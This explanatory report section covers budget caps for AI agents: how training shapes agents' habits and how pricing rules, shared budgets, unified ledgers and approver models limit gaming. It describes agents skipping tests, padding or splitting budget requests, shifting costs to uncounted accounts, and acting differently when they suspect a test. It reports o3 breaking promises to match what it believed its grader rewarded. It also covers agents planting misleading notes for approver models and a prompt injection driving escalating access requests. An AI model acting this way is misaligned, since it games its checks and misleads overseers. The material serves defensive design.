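A model doesn't need to understand a scoring rule for the rule to shape its habits. Training reinforces everything that tends to accompany a high score, much as natural selection preserves traits that accompany survival. Biologists describe this with the Price equation, which divides the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in the average trait = effect of selection + change during transmission

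The first part depends on whether individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second covers differences between parents and their offspring.

Suppose half of an agent's successful runs skip the tests and use 40% of the budget, while the other half run them and use 80%. If the grader doesn't notice the missing tests, the rule that charges from the first turn gives the two kinds of run 0.8 and 0.6 points. If runs multiplied in proportion to their scores, the share that skipped the tests would rise from 50% to

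0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

after one round. Reinforcement learning doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it pushes in the same direction.

When the budget leaves room for the tests, the zero rule gives both the careful and the careless run one point, so the agent has no incentive to skip them. If running the tests takes the agent over the limit, the careful run scores 0 and the careless one still scores 1. A hard limit can therefore leave good habits intact when it is loose but badly damage them when it is tight, while a penalty on every turn always gives the agent a mild incentive to skip tests.

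*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests whether the Price equation can describe changes inside a model. The researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked several internal features over 20 updates. They adjusted only the parts of the model after the point where they measured these features, so a given text always produced the same measurements. This removed the transmission part of the equation. The rest of the equation accurately described the observed changes, even though the reward was not based on the features.

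Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues set out a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other unwanted behaviour. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The researchers checked it on several models and reinforcement learning methods.

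A developer who trains agents under a budget could use this kind of analysis to track skipped tests, early stopping or unsupported claims. If runs with fewer tests consistently scored higher, the developer would have a warning before most runs skipped tests. The analysis would work only for habits that someone had thought to measure. Neither study trained agents to stay within a budget, so the effect on these habits is still a prediction.

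### Learning what the grader wants

Training under a budget could teach an agent a fixed habit, such as combining its calls, or a more general skill of working out what the grader counts and using less of it. The two agents would look alike as long as the grader kept counting the same thing. The second would be harder to control, because it might save tokens when the grader counts tokens and use them freely when it counts only turns.

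Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate such cases. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. Their method is to change that belief and see whether the behaviour changes too:

1. They make two copies of the same model.
2. They train one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
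3. They train the other copy on documents that reverse these preferences.
4. They give both copies a task that the model can complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor, and compare how often each breaks it.

The documents describe what people and graders want, but never show a model acting on it. The copies therefore can't simply imitate an example.

The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from two stages of a training run that aimed to improve its abilities. The figures show how often each version broke its promise:

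| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was far more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the documents were about harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, its preferences changed much less.

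They also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests during other training. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3 more attentive to its grader in these situations. The training run included no safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released. The researchers also warn that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested.

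vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, used the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This kind of training therefore doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Olmo 3 differs from the earlier model in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

One possible reason is that the training is varied. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. A habit that works in only one environment gets little reinforcement when there are many environments, but thinking about the grader can help in all of them.

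To illustrate how strong this effect could be with invented numbers, suppose that each update in which a strategy scores well multiplies the odds that the agent uses it by 1.1, and that a developer spreads 100 updates evenly over ten environments. A habit that helps in only one environment gets ten of these updates, so its odds grow by a factor of 2.6. A strategy that helps in every environment gets all 100, so its odds grow by a factor of about 13,800. That strategy could start out 5,000 times rarer than the habit and still overtake it.

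In the Apple and Oxford study, each agent trained in a single environment with one type of budget. Combining calls always helped an agent with limited turns, so it didn't need to learn anything more general about how budgets are measured. A large developer might train one model on many kinds of work, with budgets that variously count tokens, turns, money or time. If *Physics of RL* is right, that variety would favour a model that looks for what each budget counts. Such a model might also handle unfamiliar budgets better, so the developer could welcome the change without noticing the risk.

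In their work on o3, Højmark and colleagues instilled beliefs through documents partly because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants. Most budget experiments state the budget in the instructions, so they may have the same problem. A model that suspected its honesty was being tested might request a modest budget in the experiment and a padded one in ordinary work.

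Their method could get around this. An experimenter could train one copy of a model on documents saying that graders reward low token use while users want thorough checks, and another copy on documents saying the opposite. Both copies would do the same programming tasks, with no budget in the instructions. If the first copy ran far fewer tests, that would show that its thoroughness depends on what it was taught about graders. Further documents could say that graders count tokens but ignore the cost of hosted tools, to test whether the model moves its work to those tools.

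## How can a cap be designed so that gaming it does not pay?

An operator may not be able to tell whether a model has learned to look for costs that its grader doesn't count, but can often remove the benefit of finding them. Each distortion benefits the model for a different reason and needs a different remedy.

| Distortion | Why it can pay | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | A larger request costs the agent nothing | Charge for the request and credit only part of what comes back |
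| Task splitting | Each part brings a new allowance | Take every part's allowance out of one total |
| Cost shifting | The meter ignores some accounts | Count every account at its real cost |
| Spending leftovers | Unspent money is worthless to its holder | Give some credit for money returned |

### Putting a price on the request

Soviet factory managers had a reason to understate what their factories could produce, because a low target made the bonus easier to earn. In 1971 planners introduced a bonus rule meant to stop this. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed the rule in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976) and noted that it could also get a contractor to reveal a project's likely cost.

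Applied to an agent, the rule works like this. The agent requests a budget of q dollars and then does the job, which costs x dollars. Its score falls by β for each dollar it requested. It gets back α for each dollar it returns, and loses γ for each dollar it spends beyond the request:

charge = βq − α(q − x), if x is at most q

charge = βq + γ(x − q), if x is more than q

The rule requires α < β < γ. Suppose they are 0.5, 1 and 3, and the agent knows the job will cost exactly $1.00.

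| Request | Charge for requesting | Credit for returns | Charge for overspending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| $1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| $1.20 | 1.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 1.10 |

The agent scores best when it requests what it will spend. Each padded dollar loses it 1 point (β) and earns back half a point (α) when returned. Each dollar left out of the request saves 1 point but loses 3 (γ) when the agent overspends. If α were larger than β, the agent could gain points by requesting far more than it needs and returning the excess. If γ were smaller than β, it would score best by requesting nothing and overspending.

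Crediting the agent for money it returns also gives it a reason not to spend whatever is left. Similarly, the Department of Justice rushed its IT spending less when it could keep unspent money.

### How large should the safety margin be?

An agent seldom knows the cost of a job in advance. Let F(q) be the probability that the job costs no more than q. Requesting one more dollar costs the agent β. With probability F(q) the agent won't need that dollar and will get α for returning it. Otherwise the agent will need it and will avoid a charge of γ. The best request is the one at which the extra cost equals the average benefit:

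β = α × F(q) + γ × (1 − F(q))

Solving for F(q) gives

F(q) = (γ − β) ÷ (γ − α).

With values of 0.5, 1 and 3, this is 2 ÷ 2.5, or 0.8. The agent should request the 80th percentile of its cost forecast, enough to cover the job eight times in ten.

If an agent knew that a job typically cost $1.00, and the cost varied only as much as it did across Smékal's identical reruns, it would request about $1.28. An operator who wanted the request to be enough nine times in ten could raise γ to 5.5, and the agent would then request about $1.46. The three prices therefore fix the size of the safety margin, which an operator couldn't otherwise distinguish from slack, and any slack above that margin lowers the agent's score.

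Weitzman recommends setting the prices to match real costs and benefits. For an agent's budget, α would then depend on how useful returned money is. If another job can use it immediately, α should be close to β. Raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the best request to the 95th percentile, which is acceptable because a generous request does the operator little harm when the unspent money is quickly reused. A lower α makes sense if the operator has set aside computing capacity that will sit idle unless the agent uses it.

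### Where the pricing rule can fail

The rule works only on an agent that responds to its score. GPT-5.4 didn't change its spending when Ramp told it that its score would shrink with every token, so a developer might have to build the penalties into training, as Lamb and colleagues did with their budget penalties. A stated penalty might have more effect when the harness asks directly for a number. The models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested adjusted their reports almost exactly to a stated bias. The evidence from people is good. Stevens's students built in far less slack under a pay scheme that rewarded truthful targets, but there seems to be no comparable experiment with agents.

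The formula also assumes that the agent can overspend. If the harness stops the run as soon as it has spent the requested amount, the agent loses the job instead of incurring γ, and its best request depends on how much it values finishing. Suppose a job has a 90% chance of costing $1 and a 10% chance of costing $4. If the agent can overspend and incur γ, it should request $1 however much it values the job, provided it intends to finish. With a hard stop, an agent that values finishing at 5 points should still request $1, but one that values it at 20 points should request $4. Both agents have the same forecast, so the operator can no longer work out the forecast from the request.

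A high charge for overspending can also make agents cut corners. In an extension of Weitzman's model, a factory can work harder to avoid missing its target, which helps the planners because they can rely on the target. An agent might instead avoid the charge by skipping tests. Skipping $0.20 worth of tests would earn it 0.10 points if it was within its requested amount and save it 0.60 points if it was already over. The grader therefore has to check the work most carefully in runs that finish close to the requested amount.

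The rule does not remove the ratchet either. The formula assumes that the factory's managers consider only the present period. Soviet planners were supposed to fix targets and prices for five years so that a good year wouldn't immediately lead to a harder target, but Weitzman notes that planners had changed earlier bonus schemes partway through. An operator who keeps the same prices for thousands of jobs weakens the ratchet in the same way, though updating them after every cheap run would bring it back.

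Miller and Murrell (1984) raise a different objection in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*. They show that only one bonus formula produces an efficient outcome, and that this formula also determines how much each manager earns. Planners who care about the distribution of income must include it in their goal, and then no optimal formula exists. This objection matters much less for agents than for a company's staff, because agents have no income to distribute.

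### One budget for the whole family

Agents can't increase their budget by splitting tasks if a group's total budget stays the same regardless of how many agents are in it. The operator then doesn't need to know why an agent delegated its work.

One way is to divide the budget between a parent agent and its sub-agents. In *Concordat*, the software with the negative-allowance bug described earlier, a sub-agent's budget comes out of its parent's. It tracks tokens, tool calls and dollars separately, and if the parent has a limit on any of these, its sub-agents must have one too. Otherwise a parent with ten tool calls left could hand its work to a sub-agent with no limit on calls.

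Khan built a stricter version in Rust, a language whose compiler can reject some misuses of data before a program runs. Splitting a budget uses up the original and creates two smaller ones, so a developer can't accidentally spend the original again. Khan tried to write the delegation race three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. A Python program with a properly locked counter stayed within its cap just as well, so the extra protection Rust provides is against developers' mistakes.

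Dividing a budget among sub-agents can give some too much and others too little. Suppose three sub-agents get $1.00 each, but their jobs cost $0.50, $0.50 and $1.50. The third runs out while the other two have $1.00 left between them. If they return it when they finish, the harness can give it to the third. Khan's software can merge budgets for this purpose, but a sub-agent that runs out first has to wait for the others.

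A shared balance avoids the wait but may be unfair. Khan let four sub-agents draw on a single balance of $0.05, and together they spent $0.04. They made 11, 4, 6 and 2 successful calls, because whichever asked first got the money. If the fourth sub-agent had the most important part of the job, equal shares might have been better.

Agents can also try to get around a cap by splitting their requests for permission. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes deducting from an agent's budget for every minute it holds more access than it normally needs, such as permission to change files in a code repository. The budget belongs to the owner's whole chain of credentials, so sub-agents share it with their parent. The deduction depends on everything the agent currently holds, so asking for access in small pieces saves none of the budget. Recent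 requests increase the deduction for each new one, even if the system refused them.

In their simulated example, an agent is summarising user-reported issues in a public repository. One issue contains a malicious instruction that leads the agent to request access to one private repository after another. The charge rises from 3.5 units a minute for the first to 49.3 for the eighth, and the agent's budget can't cover a ninth. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the proposal on real agents. The surcharge would also penalise an honest agent that repeated a request because of a technical fault.

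Either kind of family budget works only if a new session doesn't reset it. In this proposal, a session begins only when the owner starts a task, so the agent can't start one itself. Docker's budget, by contrast, resets with every session.

### One ledger for every account

An agent can gain by shifting costs whenever the ledger records a resource at less than its actual cost. Suppose a job needs either $10 of model calls or $15 of time on a rented GPU. If the cap covers only model calls, the GPU looks free and the agent has a reason to choose it. If the ledger counts both, the model calls look cheaper. The agent would still have a reason to use the GPU if its time cost only $4. The aim is to stop rewarding agents for shifting costs without discouraging them from saving money.

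Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, drew up rules for such a ledger after building one harness and testing ten others. The total should include every request the provider billed, counted once, even if it failed or the harness discarded the reply. Sub-agents' calls should count towards the task that started them. If a model's price is unknown, the ledger shouldn't record it as zero, and a capped run shouldn't start.

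Joshi also recommends checking the spending on each account key, the credential that identifies who pays, because a key may have its own budget. A developer can test the ledger by comparing it with the provider's log of requests. In the RSIGym case, doing this for both accounts would have shown the 15 requests that were not counted in the research budget.

Joshi's own harness passed these tests, but it still doesn't charge any task for some background work, such as checking whether a command is safe or maintaining the agent's memory. An agent that moved more of its work into memory could look cheaper than it was.

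The hardest part is making the ledger cover everything the agent can use. Parkinson and colleagues propose that a single issuer provide every credential, set its limits and be able to withdraw it. Their guarantees hold only if the agent has no other way to get access, which they consider their most demanding assumption. A tool may have its own credentials, or keep an old one that the issuer thinks has expired. Removing a spare credential is still more reliable than telling an agent not to use it.

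### The price of never overshooting

A harness that must never exceed its cap has to set aside the most that each request could cost, which can be much more than the actual cost. Khan puts the usual reservation at four to six times the actual cost. Over 5,190 calls, the median was 2.5 times, but a minority of calls with very large reservations raised the average to 6.2.

| How the harness estimates the cost | Median reservation, relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
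|---|---|---|
| From the length of the text, with a fixed margin | 2.5 times | None |
| With a margin that adapts | 2.1 times | None |
| By counting the tokens exactly | About 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The figure for exact counting is an approximate range, not a median. A delay of about a second hardly matters in an hour-long run, but it adds up if the agent makes hundreds of quick calls.

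Whether a large reservation matters also depends on when the operator pays. Khan gives the example of a company that makes 1,000 runs a day at an average cost of $0.50. If it reserves six times the actual cost, it reserves $3,000 a day to spend $500. That money is tied up if the company pays in advance, but the reservation is only a ledger entry if it pays afterwards.

Reserving more than a task will cost ties up a larger share of a small budget. In a live test with a $0.05 cap, Khan's harness completed 22 of 40 short tasks, spending $0.0404, and refused the rest. The tasks had cost about a fifth of a cent each, so the remaining money could have paid for roughly five more. But reservations averaged 5.6 times the actual cost, so the harness needed about one cent to start another task, and it had slightly less than that left. Leaving that amount unspent would hardly matter under a $5 cap.

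Over-reservation can also make an honest agent look as if it is padding its request. If a job will cost $0.04 but the harness won't finish it with less than $0.05, the agent has to request the extra cent. The harness should add that cent itself, so that the agent reports only what it expects to spend. Otherwise the pricing rule would penalise the agent for an allowance the harness requires.

### Can another model decide who gets more money?

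When an agent runs out of money before finishing, someone has to decide whether more would be worthwhile. GPT-5.4 nearly always approved its own extensions, so Ramp gave the decision to a second model. The harness froze the coding agent at its limit and showed the second model the task, the tokens used so far, the files changed, and the tests and commands run. It didn't show the second model the agent's own assessment of its progress.

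The test used 100 runs that had reached their limit. Half would have succeeded with more tokens and half would have failed. The approver's instructions gave it this score:

| Decision | Run would succeed | Run would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 1 | 0 |
| Deny | ½ | ½ |

If p is the chance of success, approving earns p on average and denying always earns ½, so the approver should approve when p is above ½. Always approving, always denying and tossing a coin would each be right half the time.

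Ramp tested six models. The table shows how often each made the right decision, first with no advice and then with a short recommendation from "a colleague".

| Approver | No advice | Good advice | Bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56% | 98% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 84% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 100% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 64% | 52% |
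| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 90% | 34% |

With 100 cases, a coin toss would usually score between 40% and 60%, so only Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did clearly better than chance without advice. Opus 4.7's decisions were worth an average of 0.585 points, compared with 0.5 for always approving and 0.75 for perfect decisions, so it captured about a third of the possible gain over always approving.

Ramp's accuracy figures imply that every model approved between 53% and 59% of the runs, so they don't support its statement that four of the six approved in almost every case. The models' main problem seems to have been telling good runs from bad ones. When Ramp gave them an accurate probability of success for each task, all six made the right decision every time. Telling them only that about half of the runs succeed made little consistent difference. An operator could therefore improve an approver's decisions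 by supplying success rates from similar past runs, though real records would never be as accurate as Ramp's figures.

The effect of bad advice matters more for gaming. GPT-5.4 Mini made the right decision in only 6% of cases when the colleague recommended the wrong one. Warning the models that the advice might be wrong helped only slightly. Opus 4.6 was much harder to mislead, but it also gained little from good advice.

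Ramp didn't test whether a coding agent could supply the bad advice itself, but the approver saw the commands the agent had run, and a command can contain a comment such as "almost finished, only the final test remains". An agent trained to obtain extensions might learn to leave such messages. The harness could reduce this risk by showing the approver facts it has checked, such as the number of tests that pass, instead of the agent's text. Parkinson and colleagues similarly recommend that when a request goes to a human owner, the owner should see an explanation based on the issuer's own records.

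The threshold of ½ is specific to the experiment. In practice, an extension is worthwhile if the chance of success times the value of the finished job exceeds the extra cost. If a repair is worth $10 and the extension costs $2, the approver should grant it whenever the chance of success is above 20%.

### Slack granted on purpose

Leaving some slack in a budget can be sensible. Van der Stede considers it useful to cut slack that hides inefficiency or lets managers build empires, but harmful to cut slack that leaves room for experiments and quick responses. A tightly capped agent may likewise have no budget left to investigate an odd test result.

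Companies can grant slack openly, for a stated purpose. The best-known study of this is probably *Managing budget emphasis through the explicit design of conditional budgetary slack* (Davila and Wouters, 2005). Conditional slack is extra money that a manager gets under particular circumstances, such as when other goals become more demanding. *Budgetary Slack Will Not Let Organization Die* (Rohma and Chamalinda, 2023) reports that the earlier study found slack could motivate managers to pursue goals outside the budget.

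Rohma and Chamalinda studied a small Indonesian salt producer that also sells souvenirs to tourists. Its managers deliberately set a low financial target, with the director's agreement, so that they could develop new products and work towards a quality certificate. The evidence comes mainly from interviews with three people at one firm, who had reason to describe their decision favourably, and it doesn't show whether the company did better as a result.

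The director knew about the slack, which makes it very different from a padded request. Elmassri suggests that more managers would disclose such reserves if companies stopped treating them as bad behaviour. Similarly, an operator who punishes every generous estimate may teach people or trained agents to hide their safety margins.

For an agent, conditional slack could be a separate allowance for checking its work. The harness might give it $1.00 for the job and another $0.30 that it can spend only on tests. The agent would get no credit for returning the test money, so it couldn't improve its score by skipping tests. It might run useless tests instead, but they could cost no more than $0.30.

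### When to stop, charge or ask

A hard stop is the only one of these measures that works on an agent that ignores its score because of a fault, a malicious instruction or a lack of training. But it also cuts off unfinished work. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, a tight cap lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points.

Charging for overruns lets an agent finish a job that is worth the extra money. With γ at 3, an agent that needs another $0.50 loses 1.5 points by continuing, so it should continue only if it expects to gain more than that. The charge does not stop an agent stuck in a loop.

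Human approval is expensive for small amounts. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour and needs two minutes to understand a request, the decision costs $2, four times the extension in this example. People may also approve without much thought. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor whose users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but the rate suggests that a person who sees too many won't be much of a safeguard.

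The proposed system would reduce the number of requests by combining them. In the simulated attack, the owner sees one request for 22 repositories instead of 22 separate ones, which also makes the attack easier to spot. Any extra budget the owner grants covers only the approved items and expires with them, so the agent can't save it for something else.

Someone also has to be available to answer approval requests. Four of the five harnesses for which Joshi reports this detail wait indefinitely, so an overnight job could stall until morning. Joshi recommends that an unattended run immediately refuse anything that needs a person's approval and tell the agent why.

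An operator can combine the three measures. For a job that typically costs $1.00, the agent might request $1.28 under the pricing rule and pay triple for anything beyond that. The harness would stop it at $3.00, and a person would decide whether it could continue. If costs varied only as much as they did across Smékal's identical reruns, fewer than one run in a thousand would reach $3.00. Most of the runs that did would therefore be faulty or unusually difficult, and would justify a two-minute review.

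The operator should base the $3.00 limit on its own records of similar jobs. If the limit were a multiple of the agent's request, an agent could raise it by padding the request.
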